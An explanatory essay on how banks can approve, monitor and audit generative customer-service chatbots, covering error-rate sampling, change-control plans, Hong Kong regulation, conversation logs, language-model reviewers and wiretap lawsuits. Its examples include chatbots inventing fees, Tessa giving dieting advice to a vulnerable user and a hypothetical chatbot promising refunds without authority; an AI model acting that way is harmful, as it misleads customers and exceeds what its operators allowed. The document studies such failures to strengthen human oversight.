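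An approver can read a chatbot's instructions in an hour, but they are a poor guide to what it will send. Stoianov and colleagues tested the Qwen model before T-Tech had trained it further, using instructions that engineers had already tuned by hand. Another language model judged the written answers and found an unsupported claim, a distortion or a broken rule in 68.6% of them. After T-Tech's training, the figure was 8.6%. The judge was strict, and the 500 conversations were hard ones that the previous bot had passed to staff, so neither figure describes ordinary traffic. Still, an approver who read only the instructions would have had little warning that most of the original model's answers would fail.

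When reading the knowledge sources, the approver has to look for what they leave out. T-Tech checked 8,680 factual claims that its human staff had made to customers against the files and records available to the chatbot. Even after editors had improved the files, only 74.8% of the claims were fully supported. Staff could see customer records that the chatbot could not, and they knew things that nobody had written down. When the chatbot lacks the information it needs, it must pass the customer to a person or else make up an answer, as Sam did.

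Complete sources do not prevent every error. Stoianov and colleagues give a made-up example in which the chatbot finds the sentence "The status is updated within 96 hours" and tells the customer that the bonus will arrive within 96 hours. The number comes from an approved document, but it refers to the status update, so the reply could still mislead a customer who is waiting for money.

A system approval therefore depends mostly on the test results and on how many errors the approver is willing to accept.

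### How many errors an approval accepts

Before the tests, T-Tech decided it would accept a chatbot if fewer than 5% of the conversation segments that experts reviewed contained a critical error. In the final trial, the company randomly assigned customers to the new chatbot or its older scripted one. Trained assessors then read 722 segments from the new chatbot, counting an error only if at least three of five assessors agreed on its category. They found critical errors in 0.7% of the segments, or five in total. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3% to 1.6%, so even its upper end is well below the 5% limit.

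The new chatbot was also a clear improvement on the old one. Assessors found any error in 9.3% of its interactions, against 25.9% for the scripted bot. The share of conversations that ended without involving staff rose from 63.3% to 80.8%. The review was more careful than most companies' would be, because the assessors did not know which system had produced each reply.

The limit itself is another matter. The table applies it to the bank, treating T-Tech's segments and the bank's conversations as equivalent.

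| Share of conversations with a harmful error | Harmful conversations a month at the bank |
|---|---|
| 5%, T-Tech's limit | 10,000 |
| 3.1%, the worst version that T-Tech reviewed | 6,200 |
| 0.7%, the final result | 1,400 |
| 0.05%, the bank's assumed rate | 100 |

A limit of 5% would let the bank approve a chatbot that harmed 100 times as many customers as its present one does. T-Tech had reasons to accept a looser limit, because a mistake about a referral bonus rarely does serious harm and its old bot already made many mistakes. But the limit also did little to separate good versions from worse ones. In an earlier trial, experts reviewed 800 conversations for each of three differently trained versions and found critical errors in 3.1%, 2.8% and 0.9%, so all three passed. T-Tech chose the version with the 0.9% rate because it compared the error rates and the staff time each version saved.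 An approver who checked only whether each version passed could have chosen one with more than three times as many critical errors.

The bank should therefore start with the number of harmed customers it can defend and convert that number to a percentage. Suppose it wants to be confident that there are no more than 100 harmful conversations a month, which is 0.05%. If a chatbot makes a harmful error in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of finding none in a random sample of *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *np* reaches about 3. So if the sample contains no errors, the bank can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*.

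The bank needs 60 conversations with no harm found to rule out a rate of harmful conversations above 5%, and 6,000 to rule out a rate above 0.05%. Even if T-Tech's assessors had found no harm in their 722 segments, the bank could have ruled out only rates above about 0.4%, or 830 harmful conversations a month.

Reading 6,000 conversations at two minutes each takes 200 hours, which is a lot for one approval but far less than the 5,800 hours a month needed to approve every reply. The test is also demanding. A chatbot that harms exactly 100 customers a month would average three errors in a sample this size and pass only one time in 20. One that harms ten customers a month would pass about three times in four.

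The bank can save effort by testing the subject where the harm occurs. If 10,000 conversations a month are about fees and all 100 harmful ones are among them, the rate within that group is 1%. Testing 300 fee conversations and finding no harmful ones is enough to show that the true rate is below 1%, and it takes ten hours. A random sample of 722 from all conversations would include only about 36 about fees, so a chatbot could do badly on fees and still score well overall.

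All this assumes that the test conversations resemble real customer conversations. Stoianov and colleagues admit that they repeatedly used the same 500 past conversations to choose between versions, which may have inflated their results. Developers who keep adjusting a chatbot until it passes a fixed set of questions are partly fitting it to those questions, so the approver should keep some conversations that the developers have never seen. All this also assumes that reviewers recognise a harmful error when they read one, but they will miss some for the same reasons that approvers do.

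### Changes that end an approval

The 0.7% figure applies only to one combination of model, instructions, sources and tools. If T-Tech changes any of these, the 722 segments no longer describe the chatbot that customers use. The results of the Tessa trial became outdated in the same way after Cass's upgrade.

Changing a chatbot's model can change how often it makes unsupported claims. Two of T-Tech's versions began as the same Qwen model and used the same tools and documents, but the company trained the first to imitate another model's answers and rewarded the second for claims that the retrieved documents supported. Experts found unsupported factual claims in 5.0% of the first version's answers and 0.6% of the second's. An approver could not have predicted this difference from the instructions or the sources. Many organisations rent a model from a supplier that may replace it with a newer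 one under the same name, so the approval should specify an exact version, and the contract should require notice before the supplier withdraws that version.

Instructions are more dangerous because they are easier to change. An employee can add a sentence in a minute. When T-Tech had software search for better instructions for the untrained model, the selected version clarified some steps and added a checklist about missing bonuses. The share of answers that the judge flagged for invented content fell from 68.6% to 58.6%, but testing for that alone would have missed a drop in the share of outcomes that addressed what the customer needed, from 89.0% to 84.8%.

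The approval needed for a change to the chatbot's sources depends on the change. A new figure in the price list alters one fact, and the cards department can approve it as it would a scripted reply. Adding a brochure about mortgages is different because it lets the chatbot answer questions on a subject that nobody tested.

New tools deserve the most scrutiny when they let the chatbot change something. T-Tech's tools can only look up information, and Stoianov and colleagues say that their results do not establish reliability for chatbots with wider powers. If the bank adds a tool that pays refunds, the chatbot could pay the wrong person, which is worse than giving a customer false information about money. Good answers about fees, however many, are not evidence that the chatbot handles refunds well.

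An approval can also go out of date while the software stays the same. For example, customers may ask about a new card, or a rule may change without anyone updating the file. T-Tech's trial lasted eight days, followed by about five weeks of monitoring, and the company does not claim that the system will stay reliable in the long term if customers' requests, product rules or connected systems change. Approval of a system therefore needs an expiry date as much as approval of a scripted reply does. Reviewers who sample conversations after launch may find that the approval should end sooner.

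### Approving a range of changes in advance

If the bank followed these rules literally, it would have to repeat its 200 hours of review every time someone corrected a comma in the instructions, and staff would soon stop reporting corrections. Makers of medical software faced a similar problem, because a product that learns from new data may need frequent updates, and each significant update could require a new application to the FDA.

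In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without a new application each time. The agency's final guidance on AI software, from December 2024, recommends that a plan describe the planned modifications, set out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The protocol includes acceptance criteria, and the manufacturer does not release a change that fails them. The device must keep its intended use. A significant change to the device outside the plan, or to the plan itself, generally needs a new application.

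Suppose a company sells software that looks for fractures in X-rays. Its plan might let it retrain the software on images from new models of X-ray machine, as long as the retrained version finds at least as many fractures in a fixed set of test images. If the company later wants the software to look for tumours, the plan doesn't cover that change, however good the results.

The bank's plan could look like this.

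| Change | Test before release | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| New figure in the price list | 300 fee conversations | The cards department has approved the figure, and no reply states a wrong fee |
| Reworded instructions | 300 fee conversations and 500 others | No wrong fee, and no fall in the share of customers who get a useful answer |
| New version of the same supplier's model | 6,000 conversations | No harmful misstatement, then two weeks with 1% of customers |
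| New topic, new language or new action | Outside the plan | A new system approval |

At two minutes a conversation, the bank needs about 27 hours to review new wording and ten hours to review a new figure. Ordinary program code can do part of the review of a new figure by comparing every fee in a reply with the price list.

Small changes can still add up to a large one. If harmful errors started at 1% of fee conversations and each of 20 permitted changes raised that rate by 5% (to 1.05% after the first), the final rate would be 2.65 times the original, but no test of 300 conversations would detect any one of the increases. The bank should therefore compare each new version with the one it first approved as well as the previous one. It should also let the plan expire after about a year.

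The FDA is independent of the medical device manufacturers whose plans it approves, whereas a bank would normally approve its own plan. At a minimum, the person who signs the plan should not belong to the team that wants to make the changes. Otherwise, the plan could become standing permission for whatever the team already intended to do. The plan also covers only what the bank permits internally, and does not settle whether approving the system can satisfy a legal duty to approve what customers read.

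### What Hong Kong expects of its banks

On 19 August 2024, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the city's banking supervisor, sent all banks a circular titled *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. The HKMA tells banks to keep a "human-in-the-loop" in the early stage of using generative AI with customers, meaning a person who retains control in the decision-making process to ensure that the model's outputs are accurate and not misleading.

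HKMA does not say whether this person must approve each reply. Its explanation appears under the heading of model validation, which suggests testing and approving the system, although it could also mean approving each reply, since the surest way to keep control over an output is to be able to stop it. HKMA also leaves "early stage" undefined, so a bank cannot tell from the circular whether that stage ends after a month or after a million conversations. At first, a cautious bank would have people approve replies on subjects where mistakes could be costly, and it would relax this only when the test results justified it.

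Other parts of the circular match the items in a system approval. Banks must validate the model and define the scope of each application so that nobody uses it for something else. The board and senior management remain accountable for what the application does. During the early stage, customers should be able to opt out of generative AI and ask for a person to step in, as far as practicable. A bank that cannot offer an opt-out should give customers a way to have the decision reviewed.

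Shen notes in *Hong Kong issues generative AI guidelines to banks to avoid bias* that Hong Kong's regulators have been issuing guidelines of this kind as non-binding. A bank would be unwise to rely much on that, because Raymond Chan, who heads enforcement at the HKMA, has said that the HKMA will never accept the excuse that a machine caused a failure in a bank's internal controls (*Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA*, The Standard, 2026).

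HKMA updated its general position on 15 October 2026 with a framework called ART, for accountability, resilience and trust. The Standard's *HKMA launches ‘ART’ Framework to guide responsible AI use in banking* reports that the new guidance has nine principles, and that accountability now requires clear ownership and human oversight throughout the life of an AI system. This is broader than the 2024 circular, which ties the human in the loop to the early stage. The new guidance replaces HKMA's 2019 High-level Principles on Artificial Intelligence. The 2024 circular builds on a different 2019 document, on consumer protection, so the circular appears to remain in force. If so, a Hong Kong bank needs a person in control of a customer chatbot's outputs at the start and some human oversight for as long as the chatbot runs.

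The bank is largely free to choose what kind of oversight to use. A November 2026 study by the research arm of Hong Kong's Academy of Finance, summarised in HK01's *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90% 金融學院：監管培訓為關鍵*, recommends that institutions base this choice on the importance, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use. This supports treating fee questions more strictly than questions about the app. The authority's own trials are less useful for setting thresholds. The Standard reports that wealth-management chatbots in those trials scored above 99 out of 100 for accuracy and relevance, but these scores do not measure how many conversations contain a serious error. If 1% did, the bank would have 2,000 such conversations a month.

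Chatbots that act for customers will probably face further expectations. In October HKMA promised a consultation on AI agents within weeks, covering accountability, risk management and the scope of what agents may do, according to HK01's *金管局推動銀行業負責任應用AI 將就代理式治理監管框架作諮詢*. The Standard adds that HKMA would explore a register of important agents and effective ways to intervene. Lai (2026), in *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI*, reports that the industry welcomed HKMA's latest paper but that smaller banks could find model governance difficult. One reason is that the number of conversations a bank must review depends on the error rate it wants to rule out, and hardly at all on how many customers it has. A bank with a tenth of the traffic would still need 6,000 conversations without an error to show a rate below 0.05%, which is almost a third of the conversations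 its chatbot handles in a month.

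## Conversation logs and review after the fact

Suppose a customer complains in September that a bank's chatbot told her in March that cash withdrawals in Spain were free. To find out what the chatbot said, the bank needs the log of that conversation. Asking the chatbot the same question again would show only how it answers in September, and since March the bank has issued a new price list, rewritten the chatbot's instructions twice and moved to a newer model. Even an unchanged model may answer differently the second time, because most language models' output is partly random.

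### What a log has to contain

If the log holds only the messages, staff can check whether the customer is right, but they can't tell why the chatbot made the mistake. To explain the reply months later, they need all of the following.

| Log entry | Example | What staff can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Full text, including links and buttons | "Taking out cash abroad is free" | What the chatbot stated, and in answer to what |
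| Time of each message | 14 March, 10:42 | Which prices applied, and whether she withdrew cash before or after reading the reply |
| Model and instruction versions | Model of 3 February, instructions no. 41 | Whether an update came just before the error |
| Text of the documents retrieved | Price list no. 12, paragraph on card payments | Whether the source was wrong or the model misused it |
| Actions and their results | Fee lookup, no result | Whether the chatbot had the figure it needed |
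| Human interventions | An employee took over at 10:51 | Who wrote what, and whether anyone corrected the error |

The bank should store the retrieved text itself, because a linked page may have changed by September. Staff can then locate the fault. If the retrieved paragraph gave a fee of 3%, the model misstated it. If the paragraph was about paying in shops, the search step failed. If it listed withdrawals as free, the price list was wrong, and other customers have probably had the same answer.

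Storage costs little. At 100 kilobytes per conversation, the bank would fill 20 gigabytes a month, which fits on a phone. That size is a generous estimate for seven replies and their source passages. Without a log, the customer may have the only record. Moffatt used a screenshot to prove what Air Canada's chatbot had written.

### Monitoring, quality review and audit

Three groups use the log, for different purposes. The team that runs the chatbot monitors totals, such as the number of failed fee lookups or of customers who ask for a person, to notice changes quickly. If the share of customers asking for staff jumps from 12% to 20% on the morning after an update, the team knows something is wrong before anyone has read a conversation.

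In quality review, trained reviewers, usually from customer service or compliance, read individual conversations and decide whether the replies were correct and suitable, so that the bank can fix the ones that weren't.

An independent audit tests whether the monitoring and quality review work. The auditors may work for the bank or an outside firm, but they don't run the chatbot or do the quality reviews, and they report to the board. They might recheck 200 conversations that reviewers had passed, or ask for proof that the bank corrected last quarter's errors.

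Monitoring is a poor way to find the bank's 100 harmful misstatements a month. If the chatbot wrongly tells a customer that her withdrawal will be free, she has no reason at that point to complain or ask for a person, and she may well give the chat five stars. To find the error, somebody has to compare the reply with the price list.

### How long a random sample takes to find an error

As with acceptance tests before launch, a random sample of *n* conversations misses every error with probability (1 − error rate)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 1 minus the confidence the bank wants, and solving for *n*, gives

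n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − error rate)

If 1 conversation in 2,000 contains a misstatement, reviewers need to read about 6,000 randomly chosen conversations (ln(0.05) / ln(0.9995)) to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Suppose the bank reviews 1% of its conversations, or 2,000 a month, which takes 67 hours at two minutes each. Reading 6,000 takes three months, during which the chatbot misinforms about 300 customers. The bank could find a misstatement sooner, with a 63% chance of doing so in the first month. However, the formula holds only if reviewers recognise every misstatement they read. If they recognise only 70%, they need to read about 8,600 conversations, which takes more than four months.

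A lower error rate would not reduce the 300 customers misinformed by the time the bank has a 95% chance of noticing. If only 1 conversation in 10,000 were harmful, the bank would need to review about 30,000 conversations, which would take 15 months, and at 20 misstatements a month the total would again be 300. This total is roughly 3 divided by the share of conversations the bank reviews. Reviewing 10% instead of 1% would reduce it to 30 but cost ten times as much.

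As before launch, reviewers can read fewer conversations if they sample only the 10,000 a month about fees, where 300 are enough for the same 95% chance. If they spent their whole monthly review allowance on fees, they would read 300 in four or five days, during which the chatbot would misinform about 15 people. But they would read no conversations on other subjects, so the bank should keep part of the sample for those.

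Two minutes per conversation may also be too little. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) reports that reviewers at the software company Sprinklr completed 10 to 15 conversations in a six-hour day, or one every 24 to 36 minutes. Their job was harder than that of the bank's reviewers, because they compared a voice conversation, a text version and an ideal version, and traced every speech-recognition error. Still, at half an hour each, 6,000 conversations would take 3,000 hours, compared with 200 hours at two minutes each.

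### Automatic screening

Software can screen every conversation and pass the suspicious ones to human reviewers. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful misstatements and wrongly flags 2% of conversations that contain none.

| | Conversations a month | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With a harmful misstatement | 100 | 90 |
| Sound | 199,900 | 3,998 |
| Total | 200,000 | 4,088 |

Reviewers get about 4,090 flags a month, of which 90, or one in 45, are real misstatements. Checking every flag takes 136 hours at two minutes each. The classifier is still useful despite the false flags, because reviewers find a misstatement about every hour and a half, compared with every 67 hours under random sampling.

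Most of the waste comes from the classifier's 2% false-positive rate. Halving it would remove about 2,000 false flags a month, while raising the catch rate from 90% to 95% would find only five more misstatements. The bank can also screen only the conversations about fees, where the classifier would raise 198 false flags and 90 correct ones. A reviewer who finds an error in almost one in three flagged conversations is more likely to stay alert than one who finds an error in one in 45.

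People usually trust the 90% figure too much. It would be a reliable average if the 100 misstatements were unrelated, but a single outdated paragraph could have produced all of them. In that case, the classifier would probably catch nearly all of them or nearly none. If it checks replies against the same outdated price list that the chatbot used, it will pass them all.

The bank therefore has to keep reading a random sample of the conversations that the classifier did not flag. This can reveal that the classifier has failed badly, but not whether it catches 90% or 95% of misstatements. If it missed 10 out of 100, reviewers would have to read more than 50,000 of the roughly 196,000 unflagged conversations for a 95% chance of seeing one, compared with about 6,000 if it missed all 100.

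### Language models as reviewers

The classifier is now often a language model that answers a list of questions about each conversation. In tests, these models have performed anywhere from better than human annotators to barely better than chance, depending largely on what they have to judge.

The most favourable result comes from customer support. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with human annotators on 522 cases, using an expert auditor's answers as the standard. The model did better than the annotators on almost all measures and worked about 15 times faster. But it was judging summaries of conversations, not replies to customers. The questions it answered were also simple, such as whether the summary covered the customer's issue and was true to the conversation, and the text it was given contained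 all the information it needed.

Outside customer service, *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 models on 1,994 items and used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement. Kappa is 1 when two reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. People averaged 0.801 with one another, and several models came close, including GPT-4.1 at 0.792.

A chatbot that answers university students' questions about policy is closer to the bank's case. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) had GPT-5.4 and human raters score the chatbot's answers from 0 to 2. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.400 on groundedness, meaning whether an answer follows from the retrieved text, and 0.144 on correctness. The model was also more lenient on correctness, with an average score of 1.44 against the human raters' 1.24. A reviewer that gives wrong answers too much credit is unsuitable for a bank looking for misstatements.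 Average groundedness scores were almost identical, at 1.67 and 1.63, even though the model and the human raters often disagreed about individual answers, so comparing averages is not enough.

Singh and colleagues compared how GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and trained reviewers scored 242 retail and telecom conversations held by voice agents. The models and the people largely agreed on how efficiently the agent had handled the conversation. In the telecom conversations, the models' scores were about four to nine times as high as the people's for whether the agent had achieved the customer's goal despite a speech-recognition error. The people's scores on the two safety measures in those conversations were three to six times as high as the models', which Singh and colleagues take to mean that people recorded far more safety events. These ratios do not establish whose scores were more accurate. The safety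 gap was much smaller in retail, so a bank could not assume that a model tested on one kind of conversation would do as well on another.

Human reviewers disagree too. In one set of conversations, one of Sprinklr's three reviewers gave the telecom agents an average of 0.273 for goal achievement, while the other two gave 0.061 and 0.134. Reviewers agreed more in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), in which three people scored 200 simulated complaints for how fairly the chatbot had treated the customer. The correlations between their rankings were between 0.77 and 0.83, where 1 would mean the same order. A bank should measure how often its own reviewers agree before it treats differences between their scores and the model's as the model's errors.

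Many companies compare a model's ratings with those of human reviewers once and, if agreement is high enough, rely on the model from then on. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) argues that high agreement doesn't prove that the model is rating the same thing as the people. It cites a study in which agreement between experts and models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of empathic communication, so one overall figure would have hidden the aspects with low agreement. The paper proposes having the model rate everything while people keep rating a random sample, and using the human ratings to correct the model's.

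In the simplest version of this idea, the model might label 4% of all fee conversations unhelpful. In a random sample of 500 that people also read, the model labels 3% unhelpful and the reviewers label 5%. The bank adds this two-point difference to the original 4% and estimates that 6% of all fee conversations are unhelpful. The better the model's ratings predict the human ones, the fewer conversations people have to read. This gives the bank a sound estimate of its error rate, but it does not identify the customers affected by errors the model missed.

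### Duties to keep records

Record-retention requirements for US brokerage firms cover what their chatbots write. FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, includes a section on generative AI, and the law firm Covington summarises it as applying the existing rules to the new software. Firms should monitor both prompts and outputs, and the level of review depends on which of FINRA's classes of communication an output belongs to.

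The underlying rule is Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. Firms must keep the business communications they receive, and copies of those they send, for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. Electronic records must be stored in a form that nobody can alter or erase, or in a system with an audit trail that lets the firm recreate the original. The rule protects the text of a conversation well, but it does not list model versions or retrieved passages among the records to keep, so a firm could keep every message for three years and still be unable to explain why its chatbot gave a particular answer.

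The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring an explanation, but for fewer systems. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and follow how the system operates. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July, had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

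A chatbot that only explains fees is not on the Act's list. It probably would be if the bank let it assess loan applicants. Even then, keeping logs for six months might not be long enough, because British Columbia's tribunal decided Moffatt's case 15 months after the conversation.

However, under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may keep personal data only for as long as its purpose for holding the data requires. Customers can ask for a copy of their data. In some cases they can also ask the company to erase it, unless another law requires the company to keep it. The bank therefore needs a specific reason for each retention period, such as customers having 13 months to dispute a fee. The chance that logs may be useful one day is not enough. The bank could delete card numbers and health details at once and keep the rest until the period ends.

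### Wiretap suits over recorded conversations

In the United States, recording the conversation can itself lead to a lawsuit. Many such suits rely on the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), a 1967 law against telephone tapping. CIPA allows damages of $5,000 per violation or three times the actual damages, whichever is greater, without proof of harm (Loring, Ramsden and Lee, *The Chatbot on the Witness Stand*, 2026). If a tenth of the bank's conversations were with Californians and a court counted each as a violation, the damages for one month would come to $100 million. Companies have reason to settle even weak claims of that size.

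Section 631 of the act forbids a third party to intercept a communication without the consent of everyone involved. A bank cannot eavesdrop on its own conversation, so plaintiffs argue that the chatbot's supplier is the eavesdropper. Some courts apply an "extension test", under which a supplier that only processes the conversation for its client is like a tape recorder, not a third party. Others apply a "capability test", under which the supplier is a third party if it could use the conversation for its own purposes, even if it has not done so.

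The capability test has helped plaintiffs at the start of a case, when the judge asks only whether their claims are plausible. Mondaq's *AI Voice Products Subject To California Invasion Of Privacy Claims* reports that in February 2025 a federal court in California let a suit over Google's call-centre software proceed. Google had argued that it could train its models on the calls only with its clients' permission and had not done so. The same court later allowed claims against ConverseNow, whose voice assistant takes orders for Domino's. ConverseNow had argued that "there is no privacy or confidentiality interest in pepperoni, sausage, or mushrooms", according to Mondaq's *Northern District Of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant*. The judge called the argument "flippant" and noted that the customer had also given her name, address and card details. In November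 2025 another California court let a claim over Invoca's call-centre tool proceed, Holland & Knight (2026) report.

Plaintiffs do worse once they have to produce evidence. A customer of the shoe company Converse sued over a chat function that Salesforce helped run. In July 2025 a federal appeals court upheld judgment for Converse (Fisher Phillips, *Federal Appeals Court Hands Out Win in Website Chat Wiretap Case*). The judges said the evidence showed "at best" that Salesforce was capable of reading the messages (MediaPost, *Converse Prevails In Privacy Battle Over Chat Feature*). The decision is unpublished and does not bind other courts (Wiley, *AI Chatbots*, 2025).

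Later rulings in the Google case favoured the company. On 22 October 2026 the court sent the claims of people who had called Verizon, Uber and Discover to arbitration, because deciding whether Google recorded them unlawfully meant interpreting their agreements with those companies. The National Law Review's *GOOGLE ARBITRATION VICTORY IN CIPA LITIGATION* adds that the court treated lack of consent as something plaintiffs must show, not as a defence for Google to prove. Eslinger's (2026) *Google Avoids Wiretap Claims Over AI Customer Service Calls* reports that the judge also dismissed the proposed class claims over Home Depot's calls.

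Suppliers that train their own models on the recordings can still face wiretap claims. In August 2026 a California court let such claims proceed against Otter, whose software takes notes in online meetings, because Otter allegedly used the recordings to improve its models, according to the National Law Review's *INVITED PARTICIPANT OR THIRD-PARTY EAVESDROPPER?*. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a newer suit by a woman who phoned a Chipotle restaurant. She says that SoundHound's voice agent took her card details and that SoundHound kept the call to improve its AI. She had heard that the call "will be recorded", but she argues that this did not tell her another company would receive it.

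Outside California, suppliers have had some success defending against claims under the federal Wiretap Act. *Eavesdropping by Algorithm* describes a January 2026 decision in which an Illinois court dismissed a patient's claim over RingCentral's phone software because the act exempts interception in the ordinary course of a provider's business. That exception has mostly helped telephone companies and similar providers, and courts have been sceptical when ordinary chatbot suppliers rely on it.

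California has narrowed its own law only slightly. SB 690, signed on 30 September 2026, ends private suits over websites and apps under the act's "pen register" provisions, which concern devices that record details such as the numbers dialled. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also applies to cases filed since the start of 2025. The bill does not change the wiretapping sections, according to the National Law Review's *California Narrows CIPA Litigation*. Pan, Kiefer and Landis (2026), in *Newsom Signs SB 690 as Privacy Plaintiffs Shift to New Theories*, expect plaintiffs to turn to those sections, although those claims are harder to plead.

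None of this requires the bank to stop keeping logs, but it gives the bank a strong reason to forbid its supplier to use them for anything else. The bank should also block that use technically, because some courts consider what a supplier is able to do with logs. Before the customer types her first message, the bank should name the supplier, say what it records and ask for her agreement. Relying on a sentence in the privacy policy is riskier, even after Google succeeded in sending the claims to arbitration, because that order did not decide whether the callers' consent was sufficient. The bank also needs consent for its own recording, since section 632 of the act covers the recording of confidential conversations.

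### What review can still repair

Suppose a reviewer finds a reply saying that cash withdrawals abroad are free, and uses the log to trace it to an error in the price list. The cards department corrects the list, and the developers ask the chatbot the original question again in several wordings and keep it as a permanent test. Adding an instruction never to describe withdrawals as free would be quicker, but it would leave the error in place for other questions and block correct answers about withdrawals at home.

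The bank then has to find everyone else who read the error. A search for the word "free" would miss "there's no charge for that". It works better to pull every reply that drew on the faulty version of the price list and have a language model judge whether each one states or implies that cash withdrawals abroad cost nothing. GPT-4o did well with summaries on similarly narrow questions, and people can check the results.

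If the error took three months to find, about 300 customers need a message. Those who have not travelled yet should get it first, because they can still avoid the fee. The message should include the chatbot's incorrect statement, the correct fee and what the bank will pay, in fixed wording that a person has approved.

Compensation may be the cheapest part. The fee on a 300-euro withdrawal is 9 euros, so refunding all 300 customers would cost 2,700 euros. The bank can use its account records to identify who withdrew cash abroad after reading the reply. In court, a customer might have to prove that she relied on the chatbot, but disputing this would cost the bank more than refunding her 9 euros.

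All this is possible only if the logs still exist. A bank that deletes its logs after 30 days but needs three months to notice an error could identify only about 100 of the 300 customers. However long it kept the logs, it could not write to people who used the chatbot without logging in, so it would have to publish a notice on its website.

Some harm cannot be undone by the time someone reviews the conversation. A bank can refund a fee or reopen an offer that a customer missed, but NEDA could not take back the dieting advice that Tessa had given to someone with a history of an eating disorder. On such subjects, the review can protect only later users.

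## Does review after launch count as approval?

Suppose a bank's chatbot tells a customer at 10:00 that the fee for cash withdrawals in Spain is 3%. At 11:00 a reviewer checks the reply against the price list and marks it "approved". The bank would like to tell its regulator that a person approves the chatbot's replies, because checking them afterwards costs far less than holding each one until someone has read it. Whether the bank can honestly say this depends on what counts as approval.

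The case against has two premises and a conclusion.

1. A person who approves something must have the power to prevent it.
2. Nobody can prevent a reply that the customer has already received.
3. Therefore, a person who reviews a delivered reply does not approve it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who disagrees has to reject one of them. Approval is defined here as including the authority to refuse. A critic could call that definition too narrow, because people often talk of approving things afterwards. For instance, an employee might buy a train ticket in March and have her manager approve the expense in April. But this example fits the premise, because the manager is approving the repayment rather than the journey, and the repayment has not happened yet, so he can still refuse it.

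### Three test cases

In the opening example, the reviewer could not have stopped the reply at 11:00, so his check was a review rather than an approval. If the reply had wrongly described withdrawals as free, he could still have saved the customer the fee by writing to her before she reached a cash machine. Preventing that loss is arguably what matters, and the chance to do so is a good reason to review quickly. But the correction might come too late, since people who ask about cash machines are sometimes standing in front of one, and she would also have to read it and believe it over the first message.

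Whether a person is reviewing or approving a reply depends on whether the customer already has it, not on how long after it was written the person reads it. If the chatbot answered by email and the software held every draft until someone released it, a person who read a draft an hour later would be approving it.

Suppose the bank opens a new chatbot to ten customers, reads their conversations the next day and decides whether to offer it to everyone. This is review for those ten customers, who have already received about 70 replies, but it is part of system approval for everyone else, because the bank can still refuse to launch. Approval protects the ten only if someone decided beforehand that they could use the chatbot safely. Their conversations are also weak evidence for the launch decision. If none contains a harmful error, the bank can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below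 about 26% (1 − 0.05^(1/10)), which could mean up to some 52,000 harmful conversations a month.

Reuse is a harder case for the argument, because the same check can come after one use of a reply and before the next. On Monday the chatbot writes an answer about withdrawals in Spain and sends it to one customer. On Tuesday a reviewer finds it correct and adds it to a library of replies that the chatbot may resend word for word. On Wednesday the chatbot sends it to another customer. The reviewer's check counts as approval of this second message, although it was only a review of the first.

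Nobody can prevent Monday's message once it has been delivered, but the reviewer could have kept its wording out of the library. Philosophers call the wording a "type" and each sending of it a "token". The argument that nobody can prevent a delivered reply is sound for tokens, but it doesn't show that a review after launch can never approve anything. A review that comes too late to approve the message one customer received can still approve the same wording before it is sent to another.

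Review after launch counts as approval of an answer's next use only if the chatbot waits for the decision before sending the answer again. If it sends the same answer 50 times a day and the reviewer gets to it after a week, 350 customers have received it without approval. The next customer must also be asking the same question, since a correct reply about shops can mislead someone who asks about cash machines. A generative chatbot seldom repeats itself word for word, so approving one reply gives little assurance about later ones unless the bank stores and reuses its replies.

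### Approving the system and supervising its replies

One response accepts the argument but places the approval earlier. The bank approves the chatbot as a system before launch, and its staff supervise its conversations afterwards. Similarly, a state tests a driver once before licensing her, and the police then watch the traffic without approving each turn she makes.

This is probably the most accurate description of how organisations control generative chatbots. It also gives later review a clear purpose, to find out whether the approval should continue. To serve that purpose, reviewers must be able to suspend or restrict the chatbot, or report to someone who can. If they can only write reports, the launch decision stays in force whatever they find.

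However, approving the system does not mean approving every sentence it produces. The person who signed the approval accepted a set of test results and an error rate, but never considered the particular false statement a customer later received. A bank that advertised "answers approved by our experts" would mislead customers if the experts had approved only the instructions and the tests.

### Ratifying a reply afterwards

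Lawyers have long accepted that a person can authorise some acts after they have happened. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), which sets out US law on people who act for others, calls this ratification. If someone acts in another person's name without authority and the other person later affirms the act, the law treats it as if it had been authorised from the start.

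Suppose a bank's chatbot promises a customer, without authorisation, that the bank will refund all her withdrawal fees for March. The next morning, a manager with authority over refunds reads the conversation and writes to tell her that the bank will honour the promise. If an employee had made the promise, the manager's message would be a clear case of ratification.

Ratification fits chatbots less well. The Restatement's commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents, so there may be no agent whose act the bank could ratify. A court might instead treat the reply as the bank's own statement from the start, as the tribunal did with the airline's chatbot in the Air Canada case. Ratification is still the best-developed account of how a later decision can take the place of an earlier one, and its limits are informative.

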